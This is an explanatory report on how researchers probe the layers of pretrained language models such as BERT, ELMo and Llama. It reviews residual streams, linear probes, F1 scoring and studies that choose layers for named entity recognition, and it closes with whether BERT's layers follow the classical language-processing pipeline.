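# What each layer of a pretrained language model encodes, and why its layers are hard to interpret and control

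## What a layer is and how researchers read it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text or a blanked-out word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of similar units called layers, or blocks. BERT-base, a small model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers, and Meta's more recent Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer produces a new vector (a list of numbers) for every piece of the text, and the next layer takes those vectors as its input. A pretrained model has been trained on a large body of general text before anyone applies it to a particular task.

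The model turns the vectors from its last layer into predictions, but it is much less obvious what the vectors from the layers before it hold. Engineers need to know this to choose which layer's vectors to use for a task such as finding company names in news reports, and researchers need to know it to choose where to edit vectors to change a model's behaviour. Both need access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from openly released models, usually with no more than about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Much larger models may well differ.

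### One sentence through the stack

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence "Janet will back the bill", which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use to illustrate grammatical tagging in *Speech and Language Processing*, might become five tokens, one per word. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. In BERT-base, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. BERT also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. The resulting embeddings are layer 0.

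At layer 0, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, apart from position, as Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. Jurafsky and Martin list six parts of speech for "back", including adjective (a back seat), noun (the back of a building) and verb, and the layer 0 vector doesn't show which one a given sentence uses. Any later difference between two occurrences of "back" has to come from the surrounding words.

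Each layer then performs two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. For "back", it computes a weight for every token it may use, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the vector for "back". It does this several times in parallel with different weights; BERT-base has 12 of these "heads" per layer. The feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately and adds the output to that vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

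Write h(l) for the hidden state after l layers, with h(0) as the embedding. The update that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* then fits on one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step works from a normalised copy of h(l), one rescaled to a standard size. The feed-forward step works from a normalised copy of the sum of h(l) and the attention output. Most recent models follow this arrangement. BERT, an older model, normalises after each addition instead, so the equation holds for it only up to a rescaling. After the last layer, a model such as Llama normalises the hidden state once more and uses it to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

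After all the updates, the final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information in it persists unless a later layer deletes it. If layer 3 adds a component to the vector for "back" that marks it as a verb, layers 4 and 10 can both build on that mark without the layers in between having to pass it along. But layer 7 could delete the mark by adding the negative of that component. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in feed-forward neurons whose output weights point roughly opposite to their input weights.

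Csordás and colleagues looked for the same thing in Llama 3.1 70B, an unusually large model for this literature. They measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds and what the stream already contains. A value near zero suggests that the layer is adding something new, a negative value that it is erasing what is there, and a positive value that it is strengthening it. After a short early phase of strengthening, layers in the first half of the network mostly erased existing content. The similarity turned sharply positive around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was there. These averages come from ten maths problems, and the researchers acknowledge that if a layer erases one thing and adds another, the measure does not show the addition.

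Accumulation also makes the states of neighbouring layers look alike, even when the layers add unrelated things. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) work out an idealised case in which every layer's addition is the same size and unrelated to the others. The states after layers 15 and 16 then have a similarity of 15/16, or 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. They summarise a stack of layers by its effective depth, which is 1 if all the layers' states are alike and equals the number of layers if the states are all unrelated. The idealised stack has an effective depth of 2L/(L+1) for L layers, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen decoder models they measured came out 20 to 44 per cent below the idealised score, largely because real layers make correlated additions. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that models waste their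 layers. But if a property scores about the same at layers 15 and 16, much of that agreement may come from the additions the two states share.

### Encoders, decoders and what they train on

Transformers come in two main kinds, which differ in which tokens attention can use. In an encoder such as BERT, the hidden state for "back" can depend on the whole sentence. In a decoder such as Llama or the GPT models, it can depend only on "Janet will back", so "the bill" has no effect on it at any layer. This restriction hardly matters here, because "will" is a good clue that a verb follows. It matters a great deal in another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "Washington went up 2 games to 1 in the four-game series". Washington is the first word, so its hidden state in a decoder cannot depend on the later mention of games, and no layer can identify it as a team rather than a city from this sentence.

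The two kinds also train on different tasks. BERT's main task is masked-word prediction, in which Devlin and colleagues pick 15 per cent of the tokens at random and train the model to recover them. If the chosen word is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", a special mask symbol replaces it 80 per cent of the time, a random word such as "apple" replaces it 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise it stays as it is. Because the model cannot tell which ordinary-looking words are replacements, it needs a usable vector for every token, not only the masked ones. Decoders train on next-word prediction at every position. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking, in which a token and everything to its right are hidden and the model predicts that token.

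Decoders now dominate because they generate text well, but encoders are still widely used for sorting and searching text. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025. BERT and Llama differ in size, training data and age as well as in the direction of attention, so a difference between their layers could come from any of these. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models, one encoder and one decoder, at six sizes from 17 million to one billion parameters. The two models in a pair share data, architecture and recipe and differ only in attention pattern and training task. Few layer studies have had such closely matched pairs. The encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with one billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had extra training on masked words.

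Neither training task assigns a linguistic job, such as handling grammar or names, to a particular layer. Training scores only the model's final predictions and adjusts all the layers together to improve them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model handles grammar in its early layers and meaning in its later ones, and the result could differ from one model to the next.

Researchers can learn little about what a hidden state encodes by looking at its individual numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no general reason to expect the 200th number to stand for "verb". Researchers need a method that can find a property that may lie in any direction of the space.

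### Probes and their scores

Researchers usually read a layer with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model is f, and f_l(x) is its representation of the text x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a label z, such as a part of speech.

A researcher trains a part-of-speech probe on sentences in which people have labelled every word. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, records each word's hidden state at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the labels from those vectors. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences and repeats the procedure for each layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the label with the highest score. Each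 hidden state in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so a linear probe for the 17 parts of speech in a common labelling scheme has about 13,000 weights, compared with the model's 110 million parameters.

Part-of-speech probes are usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of labels that match the human ones. A score of 87.8, Belinkov's hypothetical example, would be poor for English. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of the sentence, gets about 92 per cent, while people and the best systems reach about 97, so the useful range is only about five points. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) fitted linear probes to ELMo, an earlier model with two recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. The probes scored 97.3 on the lower layer and 96.8 on the upper one.

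The baseline for a layer is therefore layer 0. A probe on the embeddings can do little more than memorise the likeliest tag for each word, so a gain at a later layer reflects what the model has added from context. This holds only if the probe takes one token at a time. When Devlin and colleagues compared BERT's layers on recognising names, they put a two-layer recurrent network on top of the vectors, which can gather context itself, even from layer 0. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself or memorise it from the training labels. Researchers check for memorising with a control called selectivity, which compares the probe's scores on the real labels and on arbitrary ones.

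Accuracy works badly for named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each as a person, place, organisation and so on. Most words are not names, so a system that finds no names at all can still label most words correctly. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of the system's proposed names that are right) with recall (the share of the true names that it finds):

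F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The sentence "Jane Villanueva of United Airlines Holding discussed the Chicago route." contains three names. If a system finds "Jane Villanueva", marks only "United Airlines" as the company, and misses "Chicago", it labels 9 of 11 tokens correctly, counting the full stop, so its accuracy is 82 per cent. But a name counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4, or 40 out of 100.

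### One layer, several layers or a mixture

Using a frozen model's hidden states as features for a task requires choosing among its layers. Two common ways are to take a single layer or to concatenate the vectors from several. A single layer keeps the vectors short, but finding a suitable one means testing different layers. Concatenation keeps all the information in the chosen layers but makes the classifier's input larger. Four layers of BERT-base, for example, give 3,072 numbers per token, four times as many as one layer.

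The remaining option is the scalar mix, a weighted average of all the layers whose weights are learned along with the task. Peters and colleagues introduced it for ELMo:

mix = γ × [s(0)h(0) + s(1)h(1) + … + s(L)h(L)]

The softmax function converts freely adjustable numbers w(j) into the weights s(j) = exp(w(j)) / [exp(w(0)) + … + exp(w(L))], which are positive and sum to 1. The factor γ then rescales the weighted average. For example, if three layers have w = (0, 0.69, 0), the exponentials are about 1, 2 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If a token's hidden states are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8), their weighted average is (2, 3), and with γ = 2 the mix is (4, 6). When Peters and colleagues left out γ while using only the top layer, training on one of their tasks failed completely.

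The learned weights are an imperfect guide to where a task's information lies. A layer whose vectors are longer contributes more at the same weight, and hidden states in models like Llama grow rapidly with depth. A transformer's layers also overlap, because h(2) already contains h(1), which contains h(0). Although layer 1 has the largest of the weights above, if we ignore γ, the embedding enters the mix at full strength, the first layer's own addition at 0.75 and the second layer's at 0.25.

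### Four meanings of "encodes"

Papers often say that a layer "encodes" part of speech, or names, because a probe can predict them from the layer's hidden states. Belinkov's main criticism of this method is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a good score shows that the hidden states correlate with a property, not whether the model uses the property. In one experiment Belinkov describes, probes could predict a property even though the researchers had designed the training data to make that property useless for the model's task.

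The word "encodes" covers at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A property is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's hidden states. It is localised if it is concentrated in a few layers. It is used if removing it from a layer changes the model's own predictions. It is changeable at a layer if editing the hidden states there alters the property in the model's output as intended.

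## Choosing layers for named entity recognition by trial

Researchers first chose layers for named entity recognition by trying a few layers and combinations and keeping whichever gave the highest F1. Most of them never asked whether entity types are localised in particular layers or whether the model uses them. Others then reused the best-scoring choices on new models, where those choices did not always score highest.

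Most of these trials used the English part of CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked each name as a person, location, organisation or "miscellaneous". Systems learn from 946 training articles. Researchers compare options on 216 development articles and keep 231 test articles for the final score.

### ELMo's mix and BERT's six options

Peters and colleagues added ELMo's vectors to a standard name tagger and raised its test F1 from 90.15 to 92.22, averaged over five runs. The best earlier system had scored 91.93 using only the top layer of a similar language model. Peters and colleagues called ELMo's weighted mix of all layers the key difference between the two systems, but the scores differ by only 0.29 points, and the earlier system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs.

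The scalar mix for this task was also barely learned. Because CoNLL-2003 is small, Peters and colleagues used a penalty that pulls the mix's adjustable numbers w(j) towards zero. When they are all zero, the softmax gives each of ELMo's three layers a weight of one third. The best NER score came with a penalty strong enough to keep the weights "effectively constant", although the penalty's strength made little difference. So ELMo's NER result gives some reason to use more than the top layer, but it doesn't show which layer holds the most information about names.

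Devlin and colleagues compared layers more directly. They froze BERT-base, fed vectors from different layers to a two-layer recurrent network, and trained that network to label the tokens. They averaged each score over five random restarts.

| Vectors given to the recurrent network | Development F1 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings (layer 0) | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
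| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Last four layers, concatenated | 96.1 |
| For comparison: fine-tuning all of BERT-base | 96.4 |

The best frozen option came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning, in which training adjusts all of BERT's weights for the task. This meant that people could run BERT once, store its vectors and train small classifiers on them with little compute, while losing little performance on this task.

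The scores are weaker evidence of what the layers contain. The last layer scored 0.7 points below the one before it, perhaps because its vectors are the most specialised for predicting masked words. The weighted sum of all 12 layers scored 95.5, while the weighted sum of only the last four scored 95.9. Missing information can't explain this difference, because training could have put almost all the weight on the last four layers. Either training settled on worse weights or the difference is partly chance.

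### Five combinations out of 8,191

BERT-base produces 13 sets of vectors, layer 0 and the outputs of its 12 layers. There are 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 non-empty combinations of these sets. Devlin and colleagues tried five, and they used one of the five, the last four layers, in two ways. They tested only three sets individually, so their results don't show whether layer 8 alone would have beaten layer 11. They also gave no reason to expect four layers to do better than three or five.

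No available theory of what each layer encodes could predict which choice of layers would work best on a new model, and BERT's best choice, concatenating the last four layers, transferred badly. In *FLERT*, Schweter and Akbik (2020) compared it with a plain average of all layers, including layer 0, on XLM-R large, a bigger encoder trained on text in 100 languages. In some runs they also gave the tagger ordinary word vectors from a separate source, or gave XLM-R 64 tokens of the surrounding article on each side of the sentence.

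| Also provided | Last four layers, concatenated | Mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.17 | 94.37 |
| Ordinary word vectors | 92.19 | 95.63 |
| Surrounding text | 94.23 | 96.09 |
| Both | 94.61 | 96.53 |

These are again F1 scores on the English development set. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT as much of the surrounding document as they could, so the row with surrounding text most closely matches their experiment. In that row, the average of all layers scores 1.9 points higher. Schweter and Akbik report the same pattern in German, Dutch and Spanish.

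It isn't clear why the order changed. XLM-R large differs from BERT-base in size and training data, and the tagger on top was different too. Concatenating four layers of the larger model gives 4,096 numbers per token, which may have been too many for a fairly small tagger to learn from. If so, the result reflects the tagger more than what XLM-R's layers encode. Adding the surrounding text raised the score of the last four layers by 3.1 points, about as much as switching to the other set of layers did.

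### Small differences on a development set

Trying all 8,191 combinations with five restarts each would take about 41,000 training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier. But a larger search makes the best score less trustworthy.

A development score depends partly on an option's quality and partly on luck, and the option with the highest of many scores was usually lucky. Suppose six options are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The top-scoring option will look about 0.25 points better than it is, on average. With 13 options the exaggeration grows to 0.33 points, and with 416 it is about 0.6.

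Errors of that size are plausible here. The spread between runs in Schweter and Akbik's comparison ranged from 0.04 to 0.46 points, which reflects only the randomness of training, not the choice of articles. The development set contains about 6,000 names, so 0.2 points of F1 is roughly a dozen names. I would therefore disregard the 0.2-point gap between BERT's two best options, but not the 5.1-point gap between layer 0 and the best option.

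Fine-tuned BERT-base's score also fell from 96.4 on the development articles to 92.4 on the test articles, a drop more than three times the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of BERT's options above layer 0. ELMo's score fell by a similar amount, so the test articles are probably just harder, and the drop alone doesn't show that the ranking of layers would change. But Devlin and colleagues published test scores only for the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results whether the frozen options would rank the same way on the test articles.

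Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing the layer without looking at the data they report. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which probes two decoders for facts about places and historical figures, does so in two ways. For some tests, the researchers chose the layer using a validation set taken from the training data. For others, they fixed it in advance at layer 19 of 32, or 60 per cent of the way through. Both methods are sound, but they led to different layers, since validation favoured layer 24 in three cases and layer 28 in the fourth.

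The figure of 60 per cent also appears in a much larger search. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 54,000 linear probes on nine decoders with one to 12 billion parameters. They probed eight points inside each layer on 24 text-classification tasks. The best fixed choice was the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward step at 60 per cent depth. It beat the last layer's output by 2.4 percentage points on average and recovered 86 per cent of the gain from picking the best point for each model separately.

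This is a useful default, but Odonnat and colleagues found it by trial too. Sixty per cent is the average of the best depths in the same nine models on the same tasks, and they acknowledge that they established after the fact that this depth was best. The best depth was around 70 per cent in the Qwen3 models and near 50 per cent in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The rule also may not carry over to NER, which needs a label for every token, because the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before classifying it.

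### What the classifier contributes

An F1 score depends on both the layer and the classifier trained on it. BERT's layer 0 reached 91.0 with a recurrent network on top, which could combine context across tokens. BERT's later layers added 5.1 points to what that network could achieve from layer 0 alone. With a linear probe on single tokens, layer 0 would have scored much lower, and the later layers would have appeared to add more.

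The concatenation's small lead over the weighted sum may come partly from its larger input, although a sum also loses information that concatenation keeps. Probe scores tend to rise with the number of features, so *World Properties without World Models* compresses every representation to 300 numbers before comparing them.

Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, trained a classifier to label each token from its hidden state at one layer of GPT-2 XL, a decoder with about 1.5 billion parameters. This scored 71.1 F1 on the CoNLL-2003 development set. The score rose to 90.5 when they added a second classifier, which uses attention weights to identify which tokens belong to the same name, and gave each name the type predicted at its last token.

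Their example of "New York Film Festival" shows why. When a decoder reaches "York", nothing in the text so far suggests an event, so a classifier will reasonably label the first two tokens as a place. F1 counts the token-by-token labels as a wrong name, even though the hidden state at "Festival" contains enough information to label the event correctly. Some of the 19 points come from the attention weights, which add information from every layer, rather than from better use of the hidden states. Still, this change to the classifier affected the score far more than any choice among BERT's upper layers did.

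A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses entity types in its own predictions. Researchers test whether it does by erasing entity types from the hidden states.

### Fine-tuning moves information between layers

Fine-tuning makes the choice of layer much less important. The classifier usually sits on the last layer, and training adjusts the layers below so that the last one provides the information the classifier uses. Schweter and Akbik's fine-tuned XLM-R, which used only the last layer and received surrounding text as input, scored 93.6 on the English test set, compared with 93.1 for their best frozen setup. The difference was larger in Dutch, at 94.0 compared with 91.7.

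A map of the frozen model's layers may no longer apply after fine-tuning. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned three 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six sentence-level tasks such as judging sentiment. They then trained linear probes on each layer to predict parts of speech and simple phrase boundaries, and compared the scores with those from the original models.

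BERT kept this grammatical information intact up to about layer 9 on most tasks and lost some of it above that. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose it at layer 5. In the worst cases, probe accuracy fell by more than 35 per cent in RoBERTa and more than 70 per cent in XLNet. The information in XLNet also became less spread out across neurons. Before fine-tuning, the 5 per cent of its neurons that were least useful for part of speech gave an accuracy of 91.2. After fine-tuning on a question-answering task, this fell to 10.3. In BERT, it fell only from 94.9 to 94.6.

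None of the six tasks was NER. Because NER depends more on individual words than sentiment analysis does, fine-tuning for it may preserve more grammatical information. But fine-tuning also changed which layers worked best in an image model that Odonnat and colleagues probed. When the new images differed a lot from the pretraining data, the middle layers of the original model scored best. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. The best layer in a frozen model is therefore a poor guide to where the same information sits after fine-tuning.

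### 416 places to look in Llama

Engineers can now avoid choosing a layer by asking a large language model to write out the names in a text. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists a CoNLL-2003 score of 90.0 for a system that prompts GPT-3 in this way, against 91.7 for a fine-tuned BERT tagger. The remaining advantage of using hidden states is that it takes little extra computation, because a model that is already processing text produces them anyway. Popovič and Färber's classifiers slowed text generation by about 1 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a baseline.

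*NER Retriever* (Shachar, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states in a search engine. A user types any category, such as "dinosaur", and the system returns texts that mention a member of that category. It needs vectors that place a *Microraptor* near other dinosaurs and away from the Wyoming Dinosaur Museum, so the researchers tested which part of Llama 3.1 8B best separates entity types.

They tested 13 points inside each of the model's 32 layers, 416 in all. From Few-NERD, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences with 66 fine-grained entity types, they sampled 20 types and 20 sentences for each. They took the vector for the last token of each name and formed equal numbers of same-type and different-type pairs. Then they measured how well cosine similarity distinguished the two kinds of pair, using AUC, the probability that a random same-type pair is more similar than a random different-type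 pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

The winner was the value vector in block 17, with an AUC of 0.78. Value vectors are the vectors that attention adds up in its weighted sum, and each is a linear function of one token's normalised hidden state. The other models had different winners:

| Model | Best block | Best point inside it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
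| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | Attention values | 0.78 |
| T5 11B (encoder part) | 14 | Normalised input | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | Attention keys | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 7B | 6 | Attention values | 0.56 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and a similar design, but the best block is block 17 in Llama (about 53 per cent of the depth) and block 9 in Mistral (about 28 per cent). Shachar and colleagues conclude that middle layers separate entity types much better than top layers. The table is consistent with that, but the conclusion is too general to predict the best block in either model. For Gemma, even the best point is only slightly better than guessing.

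Llama computes value vectors from the normalised hidden state, so they can't contain anything about entity type that the hidden state lacks. They are also smaller, with 1,024 numbers compared with 4,096. They probably did better because they leave out information unrelated to type. Cosine similarity takes every direction in a vector into account, including irrelevant ones, whereas a trained linear probe can learn to ignore those. A search with trained probes might therefore have ranked the 416 points differently.

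The finished search engine uses a small two-layer network, trained on two million examples from another dataset, NERetrieve, to convert each value vector into 500 numbers. Shachar and colleagues measured the results with R-precision: if 50 texts in the collection are relevant, it is the share of the top 50 results that are relevant. On Few-NERD, replacing the model's final output with the block 17 values raised R-precision from 0.08 to 0.16 without the small network (the paper's text gives 0.09 and 0.19). Adding the network raised it to 0.34. The researchers compared only these two sources in the retrieval task because testing all 416 would have taken too much computation. The network might have done as well with block 12 or block 20.

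The project used Few-NERD to choose the layer and the settings of the small network, and then as one of the three final tests. On Few-NERD, the system scored 0.34, compared with 0.22 for BM25, a standard keyword search. On NERetrieve's test set, whose entity types were absent from the network's training data, it scored 0.28, compared with 0.29 for a general-purpose text-embedding model and 0.27 for BM25.

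Reusing Few-NERD can't fully explain the good result, because the system also won clearly, by 0.32 to 0.09, on MultiCoNER 2, a third dataset that wasn't used to choose the layer. Shachar and colleagues suggest that the NERetrieve texts are easy for other methods because they often state the type outright, as when an article calls someone a French singer. This is plausible, and the strong keyword score supports it. If so, type-sensitive vectors have less of an advantage when the text already states the type.

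### Finding a name and naming its type

Shachar and colleagues used block 17 of Llama only to determine the types of names and a separate fine-tuned model to find them, so block 17 is not quite "the NER layer" of Llama. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's output with the spans annotated in the dataset, R-precision on NERetrieve rose from 0.28 to 0.34, ahead of every baseline. In the layer-by-layer probing of BERT in the next section, the probe also receives the boundaries of each name and predicts only its type.

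NER first finds the span of a name (its first and last tokens) and then chooses its type. The two steps need different information. To find the span in "Washington went up 2 games to 1", a system only has to detect that "Washington" is a name and that "went" is not part of it. To choose the type, it has to determine that this Washington is a team. Popovič and Färber found that span detection was the main bottleneck in their system.

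Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, built a detector for spans alone. It reads the hidden states from one early layer of a frozen model, in the main experiments layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each pair of tokens, it maps both hidden states to 64 numbers and computes their cosine similarity, which should be high if the tokens belong to the same name. It also gives each token a score of its own. A candidate span's probability depends on five numbers:

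- the match between its first and last tokens
- the highest and the lowest match between its last token and the tokens after the first
- the individual scores of its last token and of the token that follows

The score of the following token helps a decoder detect that a name has ended. The detector has about 274,000 parameters, compared with about a billion in the model. It was trained on passages in which GPT-3.5 had marked entities.

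Without further training, the detector found 92.6 per cent of the annotated names in 13 NER datasets combined. A system that marked every possible span would find all the names, so precision matters too. Against the datasets' own annotations, some of them made automatically, precision was only 23.2 per cent. This is largely because the detector also marks general concepts such as "philosopher", which most datasets leave unlabelled. Morand and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1 mini to judge samples of the detected spans from two datasets, and it accepted about 92 per cent. After a correction based on 1,800 human judgements, the estimate was 89 per cent. The people and the model agreed on 87 per cent of the spans, but many of those agreements would occur by chance when nearly all answers are "yes". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement.

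The researchers then trained a separate detector on each of the model's 16 layers. Performance was almost at its best on the earliest layer and stayed nearly level until it dropped at the last. They call the earliest layer "layer 0", but they number block outputs from zero, so it appears to be layer 1 in this report's numbering. This matters because each token has already been through one attention step by the end of the first block.

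For complete NER, Morand and colleagues added a classifier that names the type of each span. They took spans from layers 3 to 6, depending on the model, and types from layer 11. With Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters, this gave CoNLL-2003 scores of 84.8, 86.8 and 85.0. Layer 11 is more than two thirds of the way through the smallest model and about a third of the way through the largest. The similar scores suggest that relative depth mattered little for identifying types, at least with a classifier of over seven million parameters.

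Spans may be available in early layers, but a single hidden state takes more layers to represent a whole name. A tokenizer for the Pythia models splits 87 per cent of CoNLL-2003 names into two or more tokens. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a model could write out a full name given only the hidden state of the name's last token. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best. With these, the model reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. For random three-token strings from the same articles, the best result was 9 per cent. So by the middle of the network, the last token's hidden state often identifies the whole name, and this isn't just a general memory for the preceding tokens.

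### Spelling and capital letters

Some of ToMMeR's early result may come from the way names look. In English, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence is strong evidence of a name. Tokenizers for models like Llama give "Bill" and "bill" different tokens, so their embeddings can differ. One attention step would then be enough to connect a capitalised token with the capitalised token before it. A detector that learned to do little more than mark runs of capitalised words could find many of the names in a news article. The score of 91.0 from BERT's embeddings is consistent with this, since Devlin and colleagues used a version of BERT that preserves capitals.

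Morand and colleagues report no control for spelling or capitals, but one of their models was a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case. The complete system, trained on CoNLL-2003 and using spans from layer 3 of this model, scored 85.0, about the same as with Llama, so capitals are not necessary for finding names. But BERT uses the words on both sides of each word, and layer 3 comes after three rounds of attention, so this result doesn't show that the first layer of Llama could find names without capitals.

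Results from other languages are harder to interpret. With Llama 3.2 1B, recall was between 84 and 91 per cent in English, Spanish, French and German, but only 41 per cent in Chinese, which has no capital letters. Morand and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in tokenization and syntax and to the model's mostly English training, but their data can't separate these causes. The German results suggest that the detector doesn't rely on capitals alone. German capitalises all nouns, so a detector that did would be expected to mark far more false names there than in English, yet precision was 34 per cent in German and 33 per cent in English. However, these figures all come from layer 6, so they don't answer the open question about layer 1.

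To help settle this, researchers could convert the test sentences to lower case and see whether the layer 1 detector fails more often than the layer 6 one. They could also train the same detector on the embeddings, before any attention. If it did nearly as well there, most of the early result would come from the vocabulary.

Spelling can't distinguish two entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well hidden states separate such entities, using Wikipedia-style mentions whose correct referents were known. The researchers gave each decoder the sentence twice and took the vector from the name's second occurrence, so it could reflect the words on both sides of the name. In Llama 2 7B, the clustering score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. For example, mentions of Georgia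 the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but had separated by layer 8.

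## Does BERT follow the order of a classical language pipeline?

Before neural language models became common, software often analysed text in a fixed series of steps. It tagged each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence's grammar, labelled named entities, assigned semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally resolved coreference (working out, for example, that "Janet" and "she" refer to the same person). If BERT's layers followed this order, an engineer could estimate that entity types were encoded somewhere above the grammar and below the semantic roles, without trying every layer.

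Two papers from 2019 claimed that BERT's layers follow the order of the classical pipeline. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) reported surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported all five steps in the expected order. Many other researchers accepted the claim until *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) reanalysed both sets of results and found the evidence inconclusive.

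The classical pipeline was never very strict. Niu and colleagues point out that the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities from one step to the next instead of resolving each one immediately. The strict version became established only around 1980, and its proponents soon described it as a convenient simplification.

### The order in ELMo and its relatives

The idea that deeper layers might encode higher levels of language came partly from models like ELMo. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared four such models: a two-layer recurrent network, a four-layer recurrent network, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Each combined a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left.

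Linear probes for part of speech reached 97.2 to 97.4 per cent accuracy. They did best on the bottom layer of the recurrent networks, the second layer of the transformer and the third layer of the convolutional network. Probes for constituents, which are phrases such as "the new international space station", reached an F1 close to 80 on the best layers. In every model, the best layers for constituents were at or above the best layers for part of speech.

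They tested coreference without training a probe. In each of 904 sentences containing a personal pronoun, they looked among the earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number and picked the one whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. This found the right noun 52 to 57 per cent of the time at the best layers, which were near the top of each model. Always choosing the first noun that matched in number would have been right 47 per cent of the time.

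Finding the same order in such different architectures is good evidence that it isn't specific to one design. But the coreference result comes from a different kind of test, which compared cosine similarities. Local grammar dominated those similarities so strongly that Peters and colleagues first had to subtract an average of the surrounding phrase. A trained probe might have found coreference at lower layers.

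### Ten sentence tests on BERT-base

Jawahar and colleagues used ten existing tests in which a classifier predicts a property of a whole sentence from one vector. They took that vector from the special token that BERT places at the start of every text, and trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base.

| Property of the sentence | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 |
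|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which word it contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of its parse tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Its top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Whether the subject is plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
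| Whether the object is plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The surface properties are clearly easiest to recover from the early layers. By layer 12, sentence length is harder to recover from BERT than from a copy with random weights, which scored about 91 compared with BERT's 69.5.

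The order of syntax and meaning is much less clear. The three syntactic tests peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic ones. Some of the peaks are also almost flat. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so its peak at layer 9 means very little.

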